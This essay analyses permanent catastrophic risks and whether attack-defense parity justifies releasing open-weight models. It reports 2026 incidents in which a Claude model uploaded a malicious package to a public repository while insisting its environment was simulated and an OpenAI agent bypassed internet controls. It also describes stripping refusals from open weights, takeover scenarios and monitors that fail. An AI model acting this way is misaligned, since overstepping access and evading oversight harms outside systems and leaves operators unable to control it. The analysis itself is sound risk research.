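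The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The researchers estimated from the pooled results that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect could have been anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit. This trial is the best of these studies for judging practical help because participants had to do the physical work themselves. But it tested models that are now well over a year old, so it does not show how much today's models would help.

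There is less evidence on how much AI helps experts, who could do more with the same assistance. In 2025 a team from the Arc Institute and Stanford used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of about 300 designs worked. This was an advance in design, but the team had years of training and started from a well-studied natural virus.

These findings are more relevant to severe pandemics than to permanent harm. If AI lets many more people work with known pathogens, outbreaks become more likely, but societies have recovered from such outbreaks before. Permanent harm would require something nobody has made, such as a mirror bacterium or a disease that reached almost everyone. A model that speeds up frontier research matters more for that risk than one that helps beginners, and the novice trials did not test whether models can speed up such research.

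### Nuclear war and the winter after it

The blast and heat of a nuclear explosion end quickly, and most fallout fades within weeks. Its radiation falls roughly in proportion to

t^(−1.2)

where t is the time since the explosion. If the level after one hour is 100, it is about 10 after seven hours, 1 after two days and 0.1 after two weeks. Some longer-lived substances can keep land contaminated for decades, but only in certain areas.

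Soot could do far more harm. Burning cities might send smoke so high that rain could not wash it out, and the smoke would block sunlight and shorten growing seasons for several years. Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues (2022) modelled the effects on crops, livestock and fisheries, and counted the people who would have no food by the end of the second year:

| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
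|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smaller exchange | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger exchange | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and Russia | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The study assumed that international trade would stop. Of its starting world population of 6.7 billion, about a billion people would survive the worst of these wars. Australia and New Zealand could still feed themselves in the model. The death toll could be lower with better preparation, or higher if people fought over food.

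Critics mainly dispute the amount of soot. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated fires from a hypothetical war between India and Pakistan. Most of the soot stayed low enough for the weather to remove it, and there was little lasting cooling. Robock and colleagues replied that the simulated area had too little to burn. In 2020, a team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that the outcome depended heavily on how much fuel the fires had.

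A dense city centre and a spread-out suburb might therefore give very different results. The famine figures depend on the soot estimates, so they are best read as the effects of a given amount of soot, not as forecasts for a given war. In 2025, the US National Academies reviewed the whole chain from explosions to food supplies and found large uncertainties throughout.

Experts also disagree about extinction. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a *Lancet* commission assessed 17 threats to health this century and judged that only two, malicious AI and nuclear war followed by famine, had "extinction potential". The commission considered both improbable. RAND thought that a single nuclear winter was unlikely to cause extinction. RAND's position fits the famine estimates better, because even the worst estimate leaves many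 survivors in several regions, and the sky clears within about a decade. But those survivors would have lost much of the world's industry and most of the people who ran it, so recovery could take a very long time.

### How AI might make nuclear war more likely

The greater nuclear danger from AI is that it might lead somebody to use existing warheads, since it would do little to make them more destructive. RAND considered three ways AI could lead to their use: a government might use AI in its nuclear decision-making, an AI might deceive leaders with false messages or sensor data, or it might gain unauthorised control of weapons. The Existential Risk Observatory notes that RAND treated the last two as serious risks even though it did not expect them to cause extinction.

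Time pressure could matter as much as deception. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be a false alarm. Faster weapons and automated analysis might leave an officer too little time to make such a judgement. The Federation of American Scientists warns that AI may shorten response times. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor*, a chapter on global catastrophic risks, recommends closer study of the overlap between military AI and nuclear weapons.

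In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play 21 simulated crisis games against one another. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games. The models were playing a game in which nobody would die, so the results are weak evidence of how often a government that used AI advice would go to war, but they are a good reason not to let a model make the decision. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons.

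A small increase in the yearly risk adds up over decades. If the chance of a large nuclear war were 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of one within 50 years would be 22 per cent. If AI doubled the yearly chance, the 50-year chance would be 39 per cent. Nobody knows the true figures, and AI could also lower the risk by spotting false alarms.

### Warming that lasts and cooling that fades

A deliberate change to the climate would reach every country, but how long it lasted would depend on the substance used. If a substance has an average lifetime of τ years in the atmosphere, the amount left after t years is

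M = M₀e^(−t/τ)

where M₀ is the initial amount. With a lifetime of 1,000 years, 90 per cent remains after a century. Fine particles that reflect sunlight stay in the upper atmosphere for only about a year on average, so less than 1 per cent remains after five. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the planet by about half a degree Celsius, and the effect was gone within a few years.

An attacker who wanted to keep the planet cold would therefore have to replenish the particles every year. Holding the amount steady requires a yearly supply of M/τ, where M is the amount and τ is its lifetime in years. With a one-year lifetime, the full amount must be replaced every year, compared with a thousandth of it for a 1,000-year lifetime. Other countries would have years to find and stop the operation, and the climate would begin to recover soon after they did. The cooling would not be permanent,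 but a few years of severe cooling could still cause a famine, as a nuclear winter would.

Warming from long-lived gases would continue even after the factories that made them closed, and removing the gases from the atmosphere would be extremely difficult. If 300 million tonnes mixed evenly through the atmosphere, each tonne would be spread through about 17 million tonnes of air. Carbon dioxide is roughly ten thousand times more concentrated, and removing it is already expensive.

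A working civilisation might instead offset the warming with reflective particles in the atmosphere, but it would have to replenish them for centuries. If war or collapse interrupted the supply, most of the suppressed warming would return within a decade or two. Scattered survivors would lack the advanced industry this method requires.

The main defence against such an attack is that it would be very hard to hide. In 2018 scientists reported an unexplained rise in emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer and warms the planet. The increase was only about 13,000 tonnes a year, but monitoring stations detected it, and later measurements traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell. An attacker who added gas at that rate would need more than 20,000 years to release 300 million tonnes. Releasing it faster would require industry on the scale of a large country's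 and would be easier to detect. An AI that controlled factories and falsified monitoring data might get further, but many independent groups can sample the air.

### How strong the case for permanence is

The ranking below supposes that an attack has succeeded on the scale described. It does not rank how likely anyone is to manage it.

| Attack | Spreads or persists unaided | Anywhere out of reach | Could survivors rebuild? |
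|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Long-lived warming gases | Persists for centuries or longer | Nowhere, if the dose is large enough | Probably not in extreme heat |
| 2. Mirror bacteria | Might do both, if they can thrive in the wild | Perhaps sealed shelters, for a time | Doubtful if crops fail too |
| 3. Engineered disease with near-total lethality | Spreads while it has hosts | Isolated communities | Probably, if enough groups survive |
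| 4. Large nuclear war | Soot lasts for years | Parts of the southern hemisphere | Probably, though perhaps slowly |
| 5. Deliberate cooling | Fades within years | Nowhere, but some regions suffer less | Yes, in most cases |
| 6. Severe pandemic like those of the past | Spreads, then subsides | Many places | Yes |

Long-lived gases rank first because their physics is well understood, whereas the case against mirror bacteria depends on untested biology. The order changes if the ranking also considers how difficult the attack would be. Changing the climate would take vast industrial output over years, but a single release of mirror bacteria might be enough, if they could survive and somebody had learned to make them. That makes biological attacks the more pressing concern, despite the weaker evidence that their harm would last. Ordinary climate change belongs in a different category, and the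 *Lancet* commission listed it among the 15 threats to which it did not assign extinction potential.

Attacks could also do more harm in combination than separately. RAND observes that a realistic adversary might combine several methods, so no single one would have to kill nearly everyone. A pandemic would be harder to survive during a nuclear winter, when isolated groups would be short of food. RAND also expects a small surviving population to be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

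## Permanent loss of control without physical destruction

A nuclear winter or an engineered disease would do permanent harm by killing so many people that the survivors might never rebuild. But humanity could also lose its future with its infrastructure intact. Suppose a few people took control of every government and army, and nobody could ever remove them. A recovery curve for electricity would stay at 1, while a curve for people's ability to choose how they live would fall close to zero and stay there. Ord would call this an unrecoverable dystopia, one of his three kinds of existential catastrophe. The bombing of Iraq in 1991 destroyed far more equipment than such a takeover would need to, but engineers could have repaired that damage.

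### Lock-in, lasting domination and loss of control

A feature of the world is locked in at some moment if its long-run outcome was very uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. The philosopher William MacAskill uses this definition in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He takes it from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, and prefers it to defining lock-in as a state that nobody can leave, because an immortal dictator could give up power at any time but might never want to.

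Lock-in can be good, as a permanent end to slavery would be. Human extinction is also a form of lock-in, though it may be less complete than it seems. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, it is more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation.

Lasting domination means that a few people permanently hold power over everyone else. Loss of human control over AI means that nobody can correct or shut down AI systems that make important decisions. This loss can be brief, for example if a system escapes its operators for a weekend before someone cuts its power. Only a loss of control that is locked in does permanent harm. Domination could turn into loss of control if a ruler's AI guards stopped obeying.

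### Sudden and gradual loss

Most accounts of losing control to AI describe a sudden event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis. The usual argument for it is that a system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. A very capable AI might therefore resist its operators even if they had given it a harmless goal, such as making paperclips, as in Bostrom's thought experiment.

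Kasirzadeh contrasts this with an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and lost jobs gradually weaken institutions. Eventually a shock that a healthy society would have absorbed causes a permanent collapse, much as losing one more line can start a cascading blackout on an overloaded grid.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could permanently lose control without a collapse or an AI that seeks power. It argues that economies and states serve people fairly well because both depend on human participation. Wages make up about 60 per cent of American economic output, and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so people have influence as both workers and customers. Governments also need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

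If AI did most of the work, most income would no longer go to workers, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters. Firms that insisted on human decisions would lose business to firms that did not. The winners could use their wealth to push laws and public opinion towards more automation, which would make the process hard to stop through politics.

Ordinary statistics might not reveal the problem. In a hypothetical economy, people receive 95 per cent of all income and AI-run businesses receive the other 5 per cent. If people's income grows by 2 per cent a year and the businesses' income by 20 per cent, after thirty years people's income is 81 per cent higher, but their share of the total has fallen to about 13 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy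 until many people cannot afford necessities, even though the economy as a whole is rich.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group imagine a society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition. The feedback loops they describe only make matters worse, whereas people who feel threatened tend to organise. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could cause major conflict before the technology arrives. There are already signs of opposition. In August 2026, American lawmakers were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news story on congressman Ted Lieu's website.

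This objection is strongest while employers and governments still need people. A general strike can stop an economy that runs on human work, but would barely affect one that does not. The argument that a gradual loss of control would be hard to reverse once complete is therefore stronger than the argument that it will happen.

### Models that entered real systems in 2026

No AI has taken power from anyone so far, but in 2026 several models entered real computer systems during tests. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed, testers gave one of its Claude models a hacking exercise and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

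The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. The model kept stating that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger hints that they were real, the model largely carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. One type of monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the incident because it treated the model's claim that nothing real was at stake as true.

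Anthropic found no coordination between models, no aims beyond the exercises and no attempts at concealment. The company was judging its own products, though it has also agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator. One incident took place in January, but Anthropic did not discover it until August. Meta disclosed a similar case that month, which a testing company's configuration error had also made possible.

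In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run bypassed the company's internet controls and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI then paused the training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models.

These incidents are evidence of how operators can lose control through setup errors, weak barriers and models that explain away warning signs. The companies could still switch their models off, so the incidents are not evidence that a loss would be permanent. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. That report came out in February, before these disclosures. Axios adds that an AI would first have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown.

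### Why such a state might last for ever

The great empires of the past have all fallen. MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove the usual causes of such falls. A regime might last indefinitely if it had no outside rival, nobody inside could resist it, its rulers or systems did not age, and every successor had exactly the same goals.

All four conditions have to hold at once. Let h₁ to h₄ be the yearly chances that a regime falls to a rival, to a revolt, after a ruler's death or through a change of goals. If these chances are small, constant and independent, the regime can expect to last about

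1 / (h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄)

years. With each at 1 per cent, that is 25 years. Removing three of the four dangers extends it only to 100 years, so a regime that had solved every problem but one would still be far from permanent.

**Outside rivals.** An AI-driven burst of technological progress could turn one country's small lead into an overwhelming one. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that a world government's constitution could last for an extremely long time because it would have no rival states. But nobody has come close to ruling the world. The British Empire, the largest in history, held about a quarter of the world's land around 1920 and lost nearly all of it within fifty years.

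The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, doubts that one AI project would suddenly pull far ahead of all the others. If he is right, world domination is less likely to begin, but it would not be any shorter if it did. Hanson also expects competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, about when the earth should stop being habitable.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that AI could let a very small group watch and control a population without millions of willing officials. Enforcement may matter more than surveillance. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and well over 100,000 informants, so the government knew a great deal about its opponents. It still fell in 1989, after human security forces in Leipzig did not fire on a huge crowd that AI guards might have fired on.

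However, the regime would then depend on its AI guards doing exactly what it wanted, and developers cannot yet guarantee that. If the guards were copies of one model, they would share its flaws, so a trick that worked on one could disable them all.

**Ageing.** A dictator's death often gives opponents a chance to change the regime. Spain held free elections within two years of Franco's death in 1975. An AI would not die of old age, and MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could copy his mind into every police officer and soldier. Hanson replies that a long life does not guarantee stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their aims often change greatly, and people change their minds during their lives.

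Digital files can be copied exactly, which makes them easy to preserve. If a regime keeps three copies and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupted between checks, the chance that at least two are corrupted is about 3 in a million. MacAskill suggests that rulers could train an AI to enforce a constitution, store its weights in several places and periodically reload the original to check its successors.

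But perfectly preserving goals does not settle how they apply to new situations. The US Supreme Court read the same constitutional promise of equal protection as allowing racial segregation in 1896 and as forbidding it in schools in 1954. Consulting the original AI might reduce such drift, but it would still have to answer questions that its makers never considered. Exact copying would also preserve any mistake in the original goals. Such a mistake might take power from the rulers without returning it to anyone else.

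### How strong the argument is

A regime would not need to meet all four conditions on its first day. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which rulers who are secure for 10 years use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. If they have a 10 per cent chance of falling in each period, they have a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten periods, or 10,230 years, but they will eventually fall. If the chance instead starts at 10 per cent and halves each period, they have about an 81 per cent chance of never falling. Permanent rule therefore requires the risk of falling to keep shrinking fast enough, and nobody knows whether it would.

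MacAskill responds to the record of failed empires by comparing history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles. The comparison shows that past change does not guarantee future change, but it gives no reason to think that history will settle. All those empires had mortal rulers, human soldiers and foreign rivals, so their fall is weak evidence about a regime with none of these, though no one has ever observed such a regime.

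Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this century could shape the very distant future, admits in *Weak point in "most important century"* that his main discussion of lock-in is "pretty hand-wavy, not super thorough". The best-supported conclusion is that AI could make domination last much longer than in the past, perhaps for many centuries, but whether it could last for ever is still a guess.

### Whether this is an attack class

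A class is a group of attacks that do harm by the same means, so the label fits only the cases of lost control that involve an attacker. A group that used AI to seize a government would clearly be attacking it. In a sudden takeover by AI, the system would be the attacker, even if its developer had meant no harm. Gradual disempowerment has no attacker, because it could result from millions of people and companies each making a sensible choice to hand over one more task.

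Chin similarly treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, and avoids the term "threat modeling" because some AI risks have no clear threat actor. The difference affects which defences can work. Police can investigate a coup and engineers can try to contain a rogue model, but gradual loss of control has no culprit to arrest or single system to disconnect. Slowing it would require rules about which decisions people must keep making themselves, and countries or firms that followed those rules might fall behind those that didn't.

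### What open-weight models change

Open-weight models probably make lasting domination by a few people less likely. If one company or government had the only powerful AI, its rivals and citizens would have few ways to resist. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* warns that overcorrecting for the danger of misuse could concentrate power and lead to an entrenched totalitarian regime. Hanson similarly worries that a central authority strong enough to limit competition could freeze society's values.

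Publishing a model does not give everyone the chips needed to run it. A government with 100,000 times as many chips as its opponents can run about 100,000 times as many copies of the same model. The leading developer may also have a better model that it has not released. A dictator can use open models too, and no company could cut off a secret police force that ran one on its own computers.

Releasing a model openly makes sudden loss of control harder to contain, because the developer cannot recall the copies, whereas it can usually shut down a closed model. Rivals' models might help contain a rogue system, but only if they were reliable and did not share its flaws.

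Cheap open models could either reduce or increase the risk of gradual disempowerment. They would let more people own the AI that replaces their work, so less of the income might go to a few companies. But they would also make automation cheaper for everyone, which would increase the competitive pressure to hand decisions over to AI. Open models could therefore spread power more evenly among people even as humanity as a whole lost power to AI.

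## Does average parity between attack and defence cover permanent losses?

Some supporters of open-weight models argue that society can tolerate their release because of average parity, since over many attacks the gains to defenders make up for the gains to attackers. That would be a good argument if every loss were like a blackout. The case against extending it to permanent losses runs as follows:

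1. Nobody can recall a model's weights after their release.
2. Release puts some class of attack within more people's reach.
3. A single success in that class can do permanent harm.
4. Average parity offsets only the losses that people can make good.
5. Average parity therefore does not justify the release.

Even if the conclusion is right, a developer may have other good reasons to release a model, such as a very low chance of permanent harm or a greater danger in keeping the model closed.

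### Irreversible acts and irreversible harms

The claim about recall is the best supported. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

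Governments keep some influence after a developer releases a model's weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points. For example, the largest models need many expensive chips to run, so a government could act against companies that host a dangerous one. That would limit who can run the model, but it wouldn't recover any of the copies.

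In July 2026 a counter-terrorism specialist called the release of open-weight models potentially "catastrophically irreversible". The phrase joins two claims that need separate evidence. The release is certainly irreversible, but it leads to catastrophe only if somebody uses the model to do enormous harm, and society could repair most of the harm that open models make easier. Either kind of irreversibility can occur without the other:

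| | Harm that society can repair | Harm that nobody can repair |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can withdraw the model | A criminal writes malware with a closed model, and the victims restore their files | A closed model helps somebody make a pathogen that kills nearly everyone, before the developer notices |
| The developer cannot withdraw the model | Hackers build a worm with an open model, and companies reinstall their computers | An open model helps somebody make the same pathogen |

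Keeping a model closed gives its developer a chance to notice an attempt at misuse and stop the next one, but it does not make the model's harms reversible.

### How users remove safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of examples can be enough. Filters that run alongside a model are even easier to defeat because the user can leave them out. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them laborious.

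Most users never need to do that work, because a skilled team can strip a model of its safeguards once and publish the result for everyone to download. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that hundreds of stripped versions of gpt-oss appeared after its release, although OpenAI had delayed the release for more safety testing. In a pilot test of 27 models with terrorism-related requests, two stripped versions complied with 89 and 100 per cent of the requests.

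Removing a model's safeguards stops its refusals but adds no knowledge, so developers can guard against this by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. According to Casper and colleagues, such filtering can greatly reduce a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, and it resists tampering better than trained refusals do. But one attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective, and Tse and colleagues note that a user can supply a filtered model with the missing information.

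Filtering, the most durable safeguard, seems to work best for whole fields of science. It may work poorly for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same skills. It is therefore more promising against biological attacks, which might do permanent harm, than against cyberattacks, from which victims can usually recover.

Open weights clearly put cyberattacks within more people's reach. There is weaker evidence that they do the same for attacks that could cause permanent harm. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, models from mid-2025 gave no clear practical help, though newer models might. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

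### When one success is enough

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. "We can invent but we cannot un-invent," Bostrom writes. The hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball, which would devastate civilisation unless the world first gained far stronger policing or global governance. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question.

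Bostrom also imagines two technologies that are equally hard to use. Five semi-skilled people could make either one small nuclear bomb or a pathogen that kills billions from a single release in a year of work. Suppose 1,000 such groups exist and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding in any year, so that on average one succeeds each year. If the groups make bombs, the world suffers about one nuclear attack a year, but most cities survive. If they make pathogens, there is a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999^1000) that at least one group succeeds in the first year.

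Suppose that defenders stop 99 of every 100 attacks that would have succeeded. The world then suffers about one nuclear attack a century, which is a large improvement. The pathogen risk falls to about 1 per cent a year, but that is still a 63 per cent risk over a century. Even a very good defence may be inadequate against an attack that needs to succeed only once.

Even killing billions of people would not necessarily do permanent harm to humanity. Bostrom's threshold for "devastation" is the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade, and humanity could recover from either. Permanent harm would require something worse, and nobody has yet made anything that could cause it. The claim that one successful attack can do permanent harm is therefore the weakest in the argument. It concerns possible future attacks and is false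 for most of the attacks that open models make easier today.

### The arithmetic of ruin

A society can survive a thousand repairable attacks. Suppose it suffers ten a year for a century, and each costs 0.05 per cent of a year's output. The attacks then cost 0.5 per cent of output each year. If open models save defenders the same amount, the society breaks even, and it would probably keep growing even if the models saved nothing.

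After a permanent loss there are no normal years in which to catch up. If the yearly chance of such a loss is p, the chance of at least one in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An annual risk of 0.1 per cent adds up to 9.5 per cent over a century. The 0.1 per cent is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real figure.

Parity among attacks that could cause permanent losses would answer this worry. If ten times as many people tried to release a deadly pathogen, but defenders using the same models stopped nine in ten of the attacks that would have succeeded, the yearly risk would stay the same. Average parity is a weaker condition because it pools many kinds of attack. For example, a model could save companies $20 billion a year by finding software flaws but add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a pandemic that ends civilisation. Attack and defence might look balanced on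 average for decades, even though fixing software flaws would not protect anyone from the pandemic.

Putting a price on permanent loss and including it in the average is sound in principle, but the historical evidence for parity includes no such price. *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?* summarises Maxwell Tabarrok's argument that attack and defence have both improved greatly in cybersecurity and biosecurity over the last century without the balance shifting much. Cullen O'Keefe objects in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* that deaths in conflict, one of Tabarrok's measures, do not measure this balance.

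The record would be little help here even with a better measure. If the chance of permanent loss had been 0.1 per cent in every year of the last century, there would still have been a 90.5 per cent chance of no such loss.

### Whether defenders catch up as AI improves

Defenders may gain more than attackers in the long run. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model a program with N flaws in which attackers and defenders each find x at random. Defenders fix what they find, so attackers can use only the flaws that defenders missed, on average

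x(N − x) / N

Suppose there are 100 flaws. If attackers and defenders each find 10, attackers have 9 they can use. That number rises to 25 when each side finds 50, then falls to 9 when each finds 90 and to zero when each finds all 100. More capable tools therefore help attackers at first and defenders later.

This pattern emerges under four conditions. Defenders can hold a weak point that they fully cover, they can cover every weak point if they invest enough, attackers can exploit the gaps until then, and an attack fails if it fails at every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets these conditions, because defenders probably cannot fill the sky with interceptors. If each interceptor has a 90 per cent chance of stopping one missile and both sides fire equal numbers, one missile in ten gets through on average. An attack with 10 missiles then produces one hit and an attack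 with 1,000 produces a hundred, so the damage grows a hundredfold even though the two sides are as evenly matched as before.

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work. Covering every weak point looks much harder with pathogens than with software, because defenders would have to protect billions of people and an infection can spread from any one of them. The model also measures the attacker's average success, whereas permanent harm depends on whether any attack ever succeeds.

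### Very small probabilities

Critics can object that this reasoning would justify almost any restriction. If a permanent loss is infinitely bad, the slightest chance of one outweighs every benefit, even the benefit of publishing a biology textbook. The objection is right about risks that are merely conceivable. It would make little sense to give up large benefits to avoid a yearly chance of one in a billion, which adds up to only one in ten million over a century. That yearly chance is also less than a thousandth of the upper estimate for human extinction from natural causes, 1 in 870,000 a year.

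Restrictions also carry small chances of permanent harm, for instance by helping a few people dominate everyone else. So anyone who wants to withhold a model needs a reason to think that releasing it is more dangerous, such as test results showing that the model solves problems that have held back work on a deadly pathogen. The objection has little force if the risk is 0.1 per cent a year, because that adds up to about a one in ten chance of ruin within a century, which is not tiny.

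### The added risk from one release

A new model adds little danger if people can already download equally capable ones. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI found that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Other leading open-weight models did about as well, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab made a similar case for its own open model, Inkling, in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), concluding that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that from existing open models.

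This reasoning can be sound for each developer and still fail for all of them together, because every release raises the baseline for the next. Özcan and colleagues call that baseline "a moving target", and Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound. If 20 releases each add a seemingly negligible 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of permanent loss, together they add 0.2 points, which amounts to about an 18 per cent chance over a century. No developer can keep the total down alone, so limiting it would take a standard that applied to all of them.

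### If closed models leak or rivals match them

A developer that withholds its model's weights may gain only a little time, because others can steal them and competitors can publish a similar model. Open models trail closed ones by only a few months, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, asks which groups a restriction actually holds back. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is

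e^(−λt)

The more likely a group is to still lack a substitute, the more a release adds to what the group can do. With Commey's illustrative rates, the chance of still lacking one after a year is 39 per cent for a sophisticated attacker (λ = 0.95) and 50 per cent for an ordinary defender (λ = 0.70). For a casual attacker with few resources (λ near 0), it is almost certain. Restriction can therefore delay defenders more than it delays states and organised criminals, but it delays casual attackers most.

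That matters for permanent harm because most states and criminals want to survive their own attacks. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Many of them may have little money or skill. One exception was Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult that sought nuclear and biological weapons.

The benefit of a delay depends on how defenders use it. At a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, a six-month delay avoids only a 0.05 per cent chance of ruin. If defenders used those months to permanently halve the yearly risk, the risk over a century would fall from 9.5 to 4.9 per cent.

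Commey also calculates whether giving selected defenders early access would help. If defenders average about five months to put protection in place and attackers about a year to find a substitute, a one-year head start has a 70 per cent chance of working. If defenders take two years and attackers three months, the chance is 11 per cent. Vaccines, air filters and stockpiles take far longer to deploy than software updates, so a short head start would probably help less against a pathogen than against a cyberattack.

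### The value of waiting

Option value is one reason to delay an irreversible step. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and work by the French economist Claude Henry in the same year developed a precise version called quasi-option value, the value of the information a decision-maker gains by delaying an irreversible commitment. According to the OECD, its conditions are uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

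Suppose an open model would bring benefits worth 10 in each of two years. The model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and if it is, releasing it in either year would cause a permanent loss valued at 150. A year of testing would reveal whether it is dangerous.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 + 10 − 0.1 × 150 | 5 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then withhold | 0 | 0 |
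| Wait a year, learn the truth, release only if safe | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |

If the developer waited a year and learned nothing, releasing would be worth 10 − 15 = −5, so withholding would be better. If testing revealed nothing, the developer should therefore release now, because immediate release has a positive expected value. But testing reveals the truth, which makes waiting worth 9 and the better choice. The option value is the amount that learning adds to the value of waiting, which here is also 9.

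Waiting is better only if the tests catch more than about 71 per cent of dangerous models. The result also depends on the value given to permanent loss, and at anything above 200 immediate release would have a negative expected value.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher's 1974 paper assumed that information arrives whether or not a project goes ahead. People learn about AI models partly by releasing them, since outside researchers can study open weights in ways they cannot study a closed model. People therefore learn less by waiting, though anything researchers learn after a release comes too late to stop that release.

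Staged access is a compromise that helps only if the developer is willing to stop at one of the stages. Thinking Machines Lab proposes widening access step by step as the evidence allows, and observes that a model held back today can become less risky as defences improve. Z.AI took a similar approach with GLM-5.3, according to Tse and colleagues, whose framework the company co-wrote. Security partners tested the model first, then more users got access, and the weights were released last. Anthropic, a competitor, still argued in September 2026 that the released model posed a major cyberattack risk, *Media Monitor* reports.

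Withholding AI models can also close options permanently. Bostrom argues that giving up technological development altogether would be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate forever. Delaying one model by a year is far less serious. A more realistic danger is that a few companies or governments keep the best AI to themselves and become impossible to remove from power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing such concentrated power the clearest argument for open models. Commey also accepts that closed systems could cause one-time losses, including "political capture".

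In the example, waiting is better than releasing by 4. If the delay also brought a 3 per cent chance of permanent domination, also counted as a loss of 150, waiting would be worth 4.5 and immediate release would be slightly better. It seems implausible that delaying one model by one year would create that high a chance, but much less implausible that keeping every powerful model closed indefinitely would. Option value is therefore a better argument for delays with a clear purpose and an end date than for a permanent ban.

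### How the answer differs between attack classes

| Attack class | Do released weights widen access? | Could one success do permanent harm? | Does average parity cover the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Very unlikely, and only indirectly | Mostly |
| Physical sabotage | Slightly, through better planning | Very unlikely | Mostly |
| Biological attacks | Possibly, and more as models improve | Yes, in the worst hypothetical cases | Only for outbreaks that societies can survive |
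| Nuclear attacks | Hardly, because few states have warheads | Possibly, if it starts a large war | No, but release changes the risk little |
| Climate-altering attacks | Hardly, because they need vast industry | Yes, in theory | No, but release changes the risk little |
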